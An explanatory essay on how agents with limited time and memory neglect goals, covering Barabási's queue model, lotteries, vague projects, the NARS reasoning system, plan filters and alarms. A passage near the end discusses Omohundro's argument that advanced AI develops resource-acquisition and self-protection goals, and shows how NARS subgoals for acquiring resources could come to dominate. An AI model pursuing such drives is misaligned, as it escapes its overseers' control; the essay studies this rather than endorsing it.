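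*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) describes a simpler agent, a person with a to-do list of fixed length. Each task has a random priority between 0 and 1. At each step the person does the task with the highest priority or, with a small probability, a random one. A new task then replaces the completed one.

Most tasks leave the list almost at once, but a few wait for an extremely long time. In Barabási's simulations, the probability of a long wait of $\tau$ steps falls only as $1/\tau$, so a wait of 1,000 to 2,000 steps is as likely as one of 100 to 200. If the person always picked at random from a list of two tasks, the chance of a task waiting more than 20 steps would be about one in a million.

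This can happen with only two tasks. Suppose the person always does the higher-priority task, and the one left on the list has a priority of 0.01. The person will do it only when the new task has an even lower priority, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. The new task then stays on the list, with an average priority of 0.005, and will probably wait even longer. *A generalization of Barabási priority model of human dynamics* (2012) describes the end point as a task stuck in the queue with priority 0. Vázquez's *Exact results for the Barabási model of human dynamics* solves the two-task case exactly and finds that the model's behavior is singular when the person always does the higher-priority task.

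A little randomness prevents this. If the person picks at random 1% of the time, the leftover task has at least a 0.5% chance of being picked at every step, so its average wait is at most 200 steps.

The fixed length of the list matters because, as Barabási notes, if the list can grow and shrink, the model becomes Cobham's queue, where this kind of tail appears only when work arrives exactly as fast as the person does it. The stated reason for fixing the length is that people can keep only a few things in mind. But with a fixed length, a new task can enter only when an old one leaves, so the model does not cover tasks that arrive when the list is full.

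The evidence from real people is fairly thin. Barabási had email records for several thousand users, but the plots that support the model show one selected user, whose reply times have roughly the predicted tail. The records don't contain priorities, so they can't establish that the slow replies were the unimportant ones. A message that never got a reply also has no reply time, which leaves out exactly the cases in which a task starved. (Barabási did check whether longer emails took longer to answer, and found no correlation.)

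*Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* also finds bursts of activity and long gaps in letters, web browsing, library visits and stock trading. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, by Amaral and colleagues, which is cited in *Waiting time dynamics of priority-queue networks* (2009), offers a rival explanation. In a Poisson process, events happen at random at some average rate. If that rate changes, as when somebody writes many emails during office hours and none at night, random timing can also produce bursts and long gaps. In Barabási's model, priorities are enough to cause extreme waits, but the email data do not establish that they are the cause in people.

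### Rising priority

A system can prevent starvation by letting a goal's priority rise while it waits. Simon describes drives that work this way. Each grows with the hours of deprivation, and once it passes a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the organism is doing. A drive usually grows faster when the body can store less of what satisfies it.

A program can do the same with points. Suppose high-priority jobs start with 60 points, low-priority jobs start with none, and every job gains a point for each minute it waits. After an hour, a low-priority job outranks any new job, so it only has to wait for the work already ahead of it.

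Raising a job's priority as it waits does not create any extra time. With loads of 0.7 and 0.5, strict priority holds the high-priority wait at 3.3 minutes for as long as the agent runs. With rising priority, the agent eventually gets to every job, but the wait for both kinds keeps growing, and high-priority jobs wait only an hour less than the others. Rising priority also favours old jobs that have lost their value while waiting.

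Interruptions also have drawbacks. Simon points out that some processing has to go on almost continuously to notice when a need has become urgent, and that the agent may abandon the interrupted work. Serving an urgent goal can then set back another one.

### Reserved shares

The agent can also set aside time for each goal. For needs that recur fairly regularly, such as sleep, Simon suggests a fixed cycle with a phase for each need. A low-priority goal then keeps its share of the time no matter how much important work arrives.

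Reserving a share of computation for the low-priority goal can greatly delay the high-priority one. With the same loads of 0.6 and 0.3, suppose the agent gives 65 percent of its speed to high-priority jobs and 35 percent to low-priority jobs, and neither kind can use the other's idle share. Both kinds then take 20 minutes on average from arrival to completion. Under strict priority, high-priority jobs took 3.25 minutes and low-priority jobs took 23.5, so the split saves low-priority jobs three and a half minutes and delays high-priority jobs by almost seventeen.

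The average number of unfinished jobs also doubles, from 9 to 18, because one share is often idle while jobs wait for the other. If each goal can use the other's idle time, the average returns to 9. So it is better to guarantee each goal a minimum share when it has work to do than to reserve time that no other goal can use.

### Lotteries

In a lottery, each waiting goal has some chance of selection at every draw. If a goal's chance is always $q$, the probability that the agent has not yet chosen it after $n$ draws is $(1-q)^n$. With a 1 percent chance, the average wait is 100 draws, and the probability that the goal is still waiting after 500 is

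$$0.99^{500}\approx0.007,$$

or 0.7 percent. This keeps falling towards zero, so the agent will choose the goal sooner or later, although no particular number of draws guarantees it. The cost is that one draw in a hundred goes to this goal even when something urgent is waiting.

Now suppose the goal's chance starts at 10 percent and shrinks by a tenth at each draw, to 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on. The agent could go on drawing forever, and the probability that it never chose the goal would still be

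$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(1-0.1\times0.9^n\right)\approx0.36.$$

This happens because the chances add up to a finite number, $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. For small $x$, $1-x$ is slightly less than $e^{-x}$, so the product is slightly less than $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. With a constant chance, the sum grows without limit and the product goes to zero. In general, if the draws are independent and no single chance is 100 percent, the agent is certain to choose the goal eventually only if the chances add up to infinity.

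Knowing a goal's chance at a single draw is not enough to tell the two lotteries apart. By the twenty-third draw, the shrinking chance has fallen to about 1 percent, the same as in the constant lottery. A goal still waiting at that point has a 91 percent probability of waiting forever if its chance keeps shrinking, and zero probability if its chance stays at 1 percent.

A waiting goal's chance of being drawn can shrink because its priority decays, as it can in NARS, or because more and more rivals hold tickets. In the second case, the outcome depends on how fast the rivals multiply. Suppose the goal holds one of ten tickets and rivals gain one ticket after each draw, so that its chances are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. The probability that it is still waiting after $n$ draws is then $9/(n+9)$, which is 1.8 percent after 500 draws and approaches zero as the draws continue. But if the total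 number of tickets grows by a ninth after each draw, as it might when every subgoal produces further subgoals, the goal's chance shrinks by a tenth each time, and it again has a 36 percent probability of never being served.

### Deadlines and full memory

A guarantee that the agent will eventually get to a goal helps little if the goal expires first. If a goal has a 1 percent chance of being chosen on each draw and expires after 50 draws, the agent will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

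Deadlines can also hide an overload. At loads of 0.7 and 0.5, the low-priority jobs need 50 percent of the agent's time but get only 30 percent. If these jobs expire while they wait, the backlog stops growing, so the agent might seem to be keeping up even though it loses at least two in five of them.

An agent with limited memory can lose jobs even when it has enough time to do them all. Suppose the agent with loads of 0.6 and 0.3 can hold 20 jobs, including the one it is working on, and deletes a low-priority job whenever it needs room for another. The list is full about 1.4 percent of the time. Nearly all the deleted jobs are low-priority, so the agent loses about 4 percent of its low-priority jobs. Because its total load is only 0.9, it would have done them all with unlimited memory.

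### Repeated postponement

Many goals, unlike those with deadlines, have no definite moment at which it becomes too late. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, give the example of writing a book. One hour of work will hardly ever decide whether the book gets written, and the writer would often rather do something else, such as read another newspaper article. Each postponement therefore seems reasonable, but a writer who postpones the work every time will never write the book.

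Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even though no action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". On their account, a writer with a project like this must do enough work over the whole period. At any moment the writer may work on the book, even if another option looks better, but doesn't have to. Tenenbaum and Raffman apply the same idea to a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, about a person who receives a large sum of money each time they turn up an electric shock by a barely noticeable amount. Every step seems worth taking, yet the person ends up in agony and would gladly return all the money.

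Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that these cases are versions of an old paradox about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, five grains would be a heap. Elson uses Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone more or less makes no difference, so the shepherd keeps putting off starting until it is too late.

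In Elson's precise version of the example, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Each stone takes half an hour, during which the shepherd misses television worth 4 units, and there are ten hours until nightfall. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 140. Waiting is the better choice at every point except the last one that leaves time for 15 stones, so ordinary maximising gives the right answer. Elson argues that in the vague version one of the postponements is still a mistake, but which one is unknowable or indeterminate.

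If the shepherd treats the vagueness as uncertainty, even the first postponement may be a mistake. Suppose the number of stones needed is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 20, and the shepherd has just enough time to move 20. Leaving out the last stone saves 4 units but has a one in ten chance of losing 200, which is an expected loss of 20. One stone therefore does make a difference on average, and the shepherd should start at once.

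This answer works less well for risks that stay the same each time. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a smoker for whom every cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and the standard theory seems to leave the smoker only two options, always smoking or never smoking. Postponing a goal can involve the same kind of risk. If each delay has a 1 percent chance of losing the opportunity, a hundred delays have about a 63 percent chance of losing it. An agent might accept the 1 percent risk every time and still find the 63 percent risk unacceptable.

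It is also unclear whether ordinary projects are vague. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) calls it strange to want a book to reach some vague level of sufficiency, and treats the interests behind such projects as matters of degree. If a better book is always worth more, then an hour of writing has a marginal value that the agent can compare directly with that of reading the newspaper. This seems right for the quality of the book, but less so for finishing it, because an unfinished book may be worth very little.

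A common practical answer is to make a plan and keep to it, for example by writing from eight to ten every morning. Such a plan gives writing a reserved share of the writer's time. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a writer who skips one planned morning and still finishes the book has done nothing irrational. White (2017) considers both the plan-based answer and theirs incomplete.

Whichever account is right, an agent that compares only its current options can't notice the pattern. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a version of Quinn's puzzle in which the person forgets every earlier choice and expects no later ones. This person also ends up in agony, but each choice was reasonable given what they knew at the time. A program that keeps no record of how long a goal has waited is in the same position, so it can't raise the goal's priority in response to the wait.

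## NARS, a reasoning system built to run short of time and memory

NARS chooses which goal to work on at random, with odds that it adjusts as it works. Pei Wang has developed the design since the 1990s around the *assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources*. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) breaks this assumption into three demands. The system must be finite, with processor speed and storage that stay the same however much work arrives. It must work in real time, where a problem can arrive at any moment and a solution may lose value while the system looks for it. It must also be open, accepting tasks of any content if they are in a format it can read.

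Openness rules out most of the methods in the two previous sections. The assistant could divide its time by marginal value only if it knew what a minute was worth on each duty, and it could predict a wait only if it knew how often jobs arrived and how long they took. Nobody can supply those figures for tasks nobody has thought of yet. NARS has no procedure for a whole task. It takes small inference steps, each needing a small and roughly fixed amount of computation. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, it stops working on a task when the task loses the competition for resources, whatever solution it has found by then.

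### One working cycle

The memory of NARS consists of *concepts*. Each has a name, such as "calendar", and links to the beliefs and tasks that mention it. A task can be new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to realise. The system repeats this cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Select a concept.
2. Select a task linked to that concept.
3. Select a belief linked to the same concept.
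4. Apply whichever inference rules fit the task and the belief, and derive new tasks.
5. Adjust the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief.
6. Store some of the new tasks under the concepts they mention.

NARS makes each selection at random from a container called a *bag*, where an item's chance is roughly proportional to its priority. To select a calendar goal, it has to draw the goal's concept and then draw the goal from the tasks within that concept. If the chances are 5 percent and 20 percent, it selects the goal about once in a hundred cycles.

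*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) explains why the system doesn't always take the highest-priority item first. Its tasks are open-ended, so it can't finish one before starting the next, and a strict ranking would often starve the rest. The priorities are also partly guesswork, and occasionally drawing a low-priority item gives it a chance to prove useful and move up.

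Each bag has a fixed capacity. When a new item arrives at a full bag, the system deletes the item with the lowest priority. A shortage of space can therefore remove a goal, which Wang's course notes, *Memory and Control*, call absolute forgetting. A shortage of time slows a goal down, which the notes call relative forgetting.

Priority decays at a rate set by a second number, *durability*, down to a floor set by a third, *quality*. With a durability of 0.9, a priority of 0.8 falls to 0.72 after one period and to about 0.28 after ten. If the floor is 0.1, the priority reaches it after about twenty periods. To save time, the 2020 design applies this decay only when the system returns an item to its bag after using it. A goal that the system never draws therefore keeps its priority, and its chance of being drawn falls only because other items arrive.

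Progress toward a goal also lowers its priority. If a goal is 90 percent achieved, the system multiplies its priority by 0.1. (The 2020 document's formula for achievement measures the gap between what the system wants and what it believes. That must be a mistake, because it would take time away from the goals furthest from success.) Priority rises when the same task arrives again, since the system combines the two priorities $p_1$ and $p_2$ into $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. But none of these rules raises a goal's priority because it has waited, so NARS lacks the protection that Simon's growing drives provide.

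A goal can also disappear before it reaches memory. New tasks first enter a buffer, which by default keeps only those from the current moment and the one before it. The system deletes expired tasks without processing them.

### The threshold for pursuing a goal

Priority determines how often the system considers a goal. Whether the system then acts on it depends on the goal's *desire-value*, a pair of numbers $(f,c)$. Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, explain the pair by counting consequences (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can take on problems of any kind). Suppose the system has evidence about $w$ consequences of realising the goal, and $w^+$ of them are good for its goals. Then the frequency $f$ is the good share, and the confidence $c$ grows with the amount of evidence:

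$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+1}.$$

Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, give the rule for acting. The system computes the expected desirability

$$d=c\,(f-0.5)+0.5$$

and pursues the goal only if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which they treat as a measure of how cautious the system is.

Suppose the assistant runs on NARS with a threshold of 0.8. Its user tells it to check the backups, which gives that goal a desire-value of (1, 0.9). Then $d=0.9\times0.5+0.5=0.95$, so the assistant pursues the goal. It has found only one reason to update the calendar, which gives (1, 0.5) and $d=0.75$, so it leaves the calendar alone. A second, independent reason would raise $d$ to 0.83, above the threshold. If the assistant then discovered that the update would also do some harm, it would have two pieces of evidence for the update and one against, and $d$ would fall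 to 0.625, below the threshold.

Each step from a goal to a subgoal lowers confidence. If the first goal has a desire-value of (1, 0.9) and every belief used has the same values, confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. At a threshold of 0.8, confidence has to exceed 0.6, so the fourth subgoal fails unless another line of reasoning supports it. Deriving it again from the same evidence doesn't help, because NARS pools evidence only from separate sources.

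The threshold can therefore cause neglect even when the system has time to spare. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Bowen Xu, 2026) contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning, in which an agent trained by reward normally takes the best available action even if it expects every action to turn out badly. NARS has the option of not acting. An idle assistant would leave the calendar at 0.75 indefinitely, and a faster processor would help only if the extra cycles produced another reason to update it. If giving this assistant more time changed nothing, that would not show that the calendar conflicted with its other duties.

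### How a subgoal can outlive its parent

When the system draws a goal that passes the threshold, it first checks whether the goal is already met. If not, and the goal is an action the system can perform, it performs the action. If the unmet goal is not such an action, the system looks for beliefs about what would achieve it and turns those conditions into new goals. The new goals go into the same buffers and bags as everything else, with no special tie to the goal that produced them.

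A subgoal usually starts with a lower priority than its parent, because the system multiplies the priorities of the goal and the belief that produced it. A goal at 0.8 and a belief at 0.9 give the subgoal a priority of at most 0.72. The subgoal can still overtake its parent if a second goal calls for it too. If that goal calls for it at a priority of 0.5, the subgoal rises from 0.72 to 0.86. The parent's priority also falls as the system makes progress on the parent goal, while the subgoal's priority stays the same.

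Wang calls the result *goal alienation*. A subgoal begins as a means to a parent goal, persists after that goal is gone, and may end up preventing what it was meant to achieve. The idea comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described how human motives become independent of their origins. Wang's examples are art, music and games, which people enjoy for their own sake whatever purpose they once served. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that banning alienation would mean banning intelligence, because a system short of resources can't always keep a record of where its goals came from, and a subgoal may still serve other goals or become useful again.

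This is a good argument against tracking every subgoal, but a weaker one against tracking only some. The 2018 version of NARS already records derivations among its internal experiences and can use them to trace where a conclusion came from. A designer could keep such records only for goals that users enter, which are far fewer than derived ones.

### Two compatible goals over several cycles

To see how these rules act together, suppose the assistant has a single bag with room for five goals. Sorting the mail has a priority of 0.8 and updating the calendar has a priority of 0.2. Both now pass the threshold. The calendar goal needs only one action, so one draw would be enough. The mail goal needs many steps. Each time the assistant draws the mail goal or one of its subgoals, it returns that goal to the bag with nine tenths of its priority and adds a new subgoal at the same level.

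| Cycle | In the bag before the draw | Calendar's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail 0.80, calendar 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | Mail 0.72, subgoal 0.72, calendar 0.20 | 12% |
| 3 | Mail 0.65, subgoals 0.72 and 0.65, calendar 0.20 | 9% |
| 4 | Mail 0.65, three subgoals at 0.65, calendar 0.20 | 7% |

If the fourth draw also goes to the mail, the new subgoal puts memory one item over its limit, and the assistant deletes the calendar goal. This happens in about 59 percent of runs, even though the mail goal's own priority has fallen. By the fourth cycle, the mail goal gets less than a quarter of the draws, because its subgoals take the rest.

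Without the deletion, the calendar goal would only be delayed. In a bag with room for $N$ items and priorities of at most 1, a goal with priority $p$ has a chance of at least $p/N$ of being selected at every draw. Even a goal with a priority of 0.1 in a bag of 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance at each draw, and because this minimum stays constant, the goal is eventually selected. The quality floor provides such a minimum while the goal is in the bag, but it does not prevent the goal from being removed. A floor of 0.1 would not have prevented the calendar goal's deletion, because its priority of 0.2 was already above that floor and still the lowest in the bag.

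Finishing the mail would only partly help the calendar. If the assistant had achieved 90 percent of the mail goal by the fourth cycle, that goal's priority would have dropped to 0.065, well below the calendar's, but the three subgoals would have stayed at 0.65. Any unsatisfied subgoal, such as an alternative way of downloading messages, would have kept taking time from the calendar even though the mail goal was nearly achieved.

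Repeating the request also works. Two requests at 0.2 combine to 0.36 and three to 0.49, but the newest subgoals are at about 0.58, so the user would have to ask four times before the assistant deleted something else instead.

A deleted goal can come back, but the goals that people give the system directly can be the hardest to recover. If the assistant deletes a subgoal of the mail goal, the mail goal can produce it again. The calendar goal came from the user and has no parent, so it returns only if the user repeats it or another goal happens to call for it.

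### What the demonstrations test

Hahm and colleagues illustrate their account with two simulated agents. The first starts with one goal, to touch a finish line, and knows that it can jump. When an obstacle blocks its way, it derives the goal of jumping, jumps, and continues toward the finish line. The second is a vehicle with two goals, to drive forward and to avoid hitting pedestrians. These goals do not conflict until a pedestrian appears in the road. The vehicle then derives a goal to brake and a goal not to drive, which together make it stop.

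The obstacle run shows that the system can produce a useful subgoal, but the run includes no unrelated goal for that subgoal to displace. The vehicle's two goals conflict over what to do next, but neither is short of processing time. With so few goals, a full memory would have little to delete. A test of neglect would need dozens of unrelated goals and a log of how long each one waited. The experimenter would then repeat the run, once with a larger memory and once with a faster processor, to see which neglected goals recovered.

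Newer work concentrates on other questions, such as how to tell NARS to avoid something. The usual way is to give it the absence of that thing as a goal, but Xu found a fault in this. In Xu's example, pressing a button is usually followed by no pain, but often causes pain when a light is on. A system whose goal is "no pain" concludes that it should press the button, and it may do so even when the light is on. The vehicle's goal of not driving has the same form. Xu's remedy is a separate kind of task, the *anti-goal*, which counts against actions that cause the unwanted event without recommending every action that doesn't. This could also save processing time, since under the old convention every harmless action can become a subgoal.

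Xu tested the remedy in four small simulations of 160 cycles each. In the first 80 cycles, the system tried pressing and not pressing, and in the rest it acted on what it had inferred. It behaved as intended in all four simulations, but each had only one thing to seek or avoid, so no goals competed. Xu leaves the question of how a system should acquire its motivations to future work.

At the *NARS Workshop* (2025) in Reykjavík, Wang spoke about letting the system treat steps of its own cycle as deliberate actions. An earlier version of this idea, in the 2018 paper, lets NARS turn its attention to a concept even when that concept has received no new task. This could bring the system back to a neglected goal, but only if some other line of thought led it there. Christian Hahm presented a method for evolving the system's settings automatically, and reported that evolved versions controlled robots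 better on certain tasks. Selecting for performance on a few tasks might well favour settings that make the system neglect everything else.

### Wang's case against optimal choice

Decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and reinforcement learning extends this to long sequences of actions. Wang and Hammer argue that both assume things a general-purpose system can't have. The agent needs a list of all its available actions, but finding the options is often the harder part of a decision. It needs a probability for every outcome, though its beliefs may be incomplete or contradict each other. It needs one function that values every state, even when its goals have no common scale and keep changing. It also needs enough computing power to run the selection procedure before the answer is due.

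NARS decides whether to pursue the goal currently under consideration, rather than choosing among all actions. It may pursue several candidates or none. It builds up desire-values gradually from whichever goals come up, so it never has to compare an action with every goal in the system.

Wang and Hammer go further and reject the classical models even as ideals to approximate, because they think a shortage of resources changes the problem itself. This is less convincing, since Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality includes the machine's limits in the standard and still defines a best program. NARS also has something like a common scale. The 2020 design document by Wang and colleagues gives the system's overall objective as raising a weighted sum of how far it achieves its tasks, with higher-priority tasks expected to be achieved more fully. That resembles the sum that the assistant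 maximised when it rightly neglected its calendar. The designers' real objection is that nobody can identify the best strategy when the future is unknown even statistically. They may be right, but then it is also hard to tell whether NARS is right to neglect a particular goal.

### Should one goal govern the others?

Wang also rejects the idea of making an AI safe by giving it one supreme goal, and NARS has none. Even its built-in measures of satisfaction and well-being compete on the same terms as everything else. A system short of time can't check each action against a supreme goal, and the goals driving it at a given moment may have drifted from the one it started with.

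The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system would develop goals of acquiring resources and protecting itself, whatever its original goals. Wang accepts in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that such goals are likely to form. But people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued above everything else, and their other goals normally restrain them. Wang's solution is to keep dangerous goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

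The rules of NARS may make that difficult. Resources are useful for many purposes, so many goals will produce the subgoal of acquiring them, and this repetition raises the subgoal's priority. If five goals each produce it with a priority of 0.4, its combined priority is 0.92. If their evidence is independent, its desirability also reaches 0.92. Since the system can always acquire more resources, it may never make enough progress for the priority to drop. The goals that are supposed to restrain it also need processing time and may get too little.

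Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI, debated the question with Wang in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Wang argued that the initial goals do not always dominate, and that a system with fixed goals, knowledge and resources would be no more intelligent than an ordinary computer. He concluded that making an AI safe would depend mostly on educating it, by controlling its experience, and that even this could not guarantee safety. He thought researchers would learn most of what they needed to know by working with "baby AGIs".

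Muehlhauser answered a week later, agreeing that a system's instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means, will change with experience. But Muehlhauser argued, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still wants them. The more knowledge and resources the agent has, the more confidently one can predict that it will achieve its final goals. Muehlhauser added that some of the safety work, such as finding out what people actually want, could start before anyone had built such a system. Wang did not respond to these points and ended the exchange, saying that trying to convince each other would be an inefficient use of their time.

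Several readers on LessWrong thought Wang had blurred important distinctions. One complained that Wang never separated final goals from instrumental ones, then noticed that his textbook distinguishes original from derived goals, but doubted that this was the same distinction. Another pointed out that a system can do harm because it is mistaken or because it has the wrong goals, and that proving mistakes unavoidable does little to show that wrong goals are. A third took the comparison with education as a reason not to build such systems, because raising children so often goes wrong. Wang held in the dialogue that nobody yet had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down. Readers of the 2012 paper asked whether Wang thought inconsistent goals were unavoidable or desirable. The textbook supports both readings, since it describes drift as inevitable and also as the source of much that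 people admire in themselves.

Muehlhauser's argument depends on the agent having time to act on its final goals. In NARS, protecting a goal would be a subgoal, which the system can derive only while it still selects the original goal from its bag. If the bag is full and the goal's priority is so low that the system no longer selects it, the system won't derive a subgoal to protect it. Greater resources would make this less common, which would support Muehlhauser's argument, unless the number of subgoals grew just as fast.

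## Other agent designs and simulated agents

NARS chooses among goals by weighted lottery. Other agents have more definite rules for when to stop what they are doing and consider something else, such as interrupts, commitment to existing plans, alarms, and checks on resources. These four rules all save the agent from thinking about every goal at once, but they put different goals at risk of neglect.

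### Interrupts

Simon argues that a mind has to do most of its work one step at a time, because parallel parts that depend on each other need a coordinator, which is itself serial. The simplest serial system has one goal at the top and a hierarchy of smaller programs below it. For example, a program for walking several blocks calls a program for walking one block, which calls programs for single steps. Everything the system does serves that one goal, so it would keep walking whatever else happened.

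An interrupt system adds a second process that checks for urgent conditions. Simon lists three sources of interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and associations in memory such as a thought that causes anxiety. A strong enough signal replaces the current goals with new ones. Simon identifies this mechanism with much of what people call emotion.

A goal is at risk if it never produces a strong signal. Events interrupt when they are intense and unexpected, and an important goal may not produce any events like that. For example, a failing disk can trigger a warning, but a calendar goes out of date without triggering one. Hunger and thirst avoid this problem because the body has a gauge for each. An agent would need a gauge for every goal it is supposed to protect.

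Simon notes that an intense and persistent signal can also keep interrupting the response it set off. For example, an assistant that got a new disk warning every few seconds, and restarted its diagnosis each time, would finish neither the diagnosis nor the mail.

Practice reduces the need for interruptions. In Simon's example, an unskilled cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can talk and stay balanced. Simon also points out that an agent can build one goal into the way it pursues another. A person who dresses for dinner satisfies hunger and etiquette with the same meal, and the chess programs of the time evaluated each move for both the safety of their pieces and control of the centre. The agent then doesn't need separate time for the second goal. But this works only when the goals can share an activity. The assistant could note the date of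 each invitation while sorting the mail, but it would still need separate time for the backups.

### Plans as filters

An agent that reconsiders everything whenever something changes may never finish anything. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) propose that an agent should commit to its plans and use them to limit what it thinks about. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that would make them miss it.

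Their design works as follows:

1. One process proposes ways to fill in the agent's existing plans, and another proposes responses to changes in the environment.
2. A *compatibility filter* compares each proposal with the existing plans. If the proposal fits, the agent weighs it against any rivals and may add it to its plans.
3. If the proposal doesn't fit, the agent discards it without further thought, unless it meets one of a set of *override* conditions. In that case the agent reconsiders the plan that stands in its way.

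The filter has to take much less computation than the deliberation it replaces. Bratman and colleagues suggest one that rules out any option that overlaps inappropriately in time or place with something the agent already intends to do. This filter treats two compatible goals that need the same ten minutes as if they contradicted each other. They also allow for "clogged" filters, which block some options that are compatible with the agent's plans.

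Goals that arrive late therefore risk being rejected. Suppose the assistant has planned to spend its first six minutes on the mail and the next three on the backups when its user asks for a two-minute calendar update. Only one minute is free, so the filter rejects the update, and the assistant never compares its value with that of the backups. If the user had asked before the assistant planned the backups, the filter would have rejected the backups instead.

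Leaving plans partly open helps avoid such conflicts. Bratman and colleagues point out that spending all your cash on lunch rules out a plan to buy a book with cash, but may not rule out a plan that leaves the payment method open, because you could use a credit card. Similarly, an assistant that has committed only to checking the backups at some point today can still fit in the calendar work.

The other safeguard is the override, and it is hard to decide how sensitive it should be. Bratman and colleagues imagine Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has brought a new picture tube to fix a blank display. If Rosie finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast off, reconsidering the plan is clearly worthwhile. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may spend a long time comparing repair with replacement, gain very little, and be late for the next job. If a slightly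 better tube is on site, whether Rosie should consider it depends on what else Rosie could do with the time.

No override can get all these cases right. To know whether deliberation will pay off, the agent would have to know its result in advance, and then it wouldn't need to deliberate. A more sensitive override misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time on pointless reconsideration. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust the sensitivity itself by tracking how often it makes each mistake.

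### Testing commitment in the Tileworld

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested the idea in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Pollack had extended an earlier version so that the agent also had to keep itself fueled and stockpile tiles. The goals were therefore mostly compatible but competed for the agent's time. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment, ranging from an agent that seldom reconsidered its options before completing its current plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Pollack tested each degree at 11 rates of change in the grid, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 time steps.

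The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world changed faster, its advantage grew and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world there is usually enough time to think, so saving thinking time helps little. In a faster world saving time helps more, but the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

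The experiment shows that commitment is enough to improve an agent's performance under these conditions. Like simulations in general, it can't show how often real agents face such conditions, because the experimenter chose how fast the world changed and how long thinking took. The score also combines all the agent's goals, so it doesn't show which of them the committed agent neglected. An agent could score well by filling holes and never building a stockpile.

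*Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares two robot control systems, one of which uses all the available information, in a complex and hostile simulated world. It finds that an agent can ignore significant parts of its environment while pursuing more important goals and still be very successful. This fits the earlier calculation in which the assistant did best by neglecting its calendar.

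### Alarms

Filters apply to options that have already been proposed. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long (1995) consider an agent that sets its own goals and may have far more than it can plan for. Because even sorting through these goals takes time, they attach an *alarm* to each one, a simple function of time that the agent can evaluate without planning. Their example is an agent that runs a warehouse.

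To set an alarm, the agent estimates when the goal is due and how long the work will take. This gives the latest sensible starting time, $t_1$. There is also an earliest sensible time, $t_0$, because frozen food, for instance, should not wait in the loading bay. Between these times, the alarm's intensity rises in a straight line from a starting value $a$ to a maximum $m$:

$$f(t)=a+(m-a)\,\frac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0}.$$

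The planner considers the goal only when $f(t)$ reaches a threshold, which is the same for all alarms. The threshold rises when the agent is busy and falls when it is not.

Suppose an order is due at minute 60 and takes 20 minutes to prepare, so $t_1$ is 40. If $t_0$ is 10 and the intensity rises linearly from 0 to 1 by $t_1$, the order passes a threshold of 0.6 at minute 28. If the agent is busier and the threshold is 0.9, the order passes at minute 37.

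The maximum $m$ reflects how important the goal is. Norman and Long borrow a story in which the heroine, Nell, lies tied to a railway track as a train approaches. The hero, Dudley, wants to save her but is also hungry, and it is lunchtime. Each alarm is close to its maximum, but the maximum for saving Nell is much higher.

In Norman and Long's main example, a customer arrives early at time 20, which pushes the alarm for that order over the threshold. The agent starts on the order, and the threshold rises because the agent is now busy. The alarm for restocking the warehouse reaches its maximum at about time 35 but is still below the threshold. The agent finishes the order at time 38, the threshold falls, and the planner takes up restocking at time 50. Restocking is only delayed here, but if urgent orders kept arriving, the threshold could stay high indefinitely. Norman and Long acknowledge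 that a busy agent will tend to leave less important goals until the last minute "or ignore them".

An alarm therefore protects a goal less than the rising priority described earlier, because the alarm stops rising at its maximum. If the maximum is 0.5 and the threshold stays at 0.6, the goal never reaches the planner. Minor goals are at risk of this when the agent is always busy. A designer could let the maximum rise with time, but then the agent would sometimes interrupt urgent work for something trivial.

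Quiet periods also help weaker goals get attention. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) simulates a day in the warehouse in which the threshold rises from 5 at six in the morning to 7.5 at eleven, then falls to 2.5 by four the next morning. A goal that can never rise above 3 would have no chance during the day but could get attention after midnight. An agent with a constant load would have no such quiet period.

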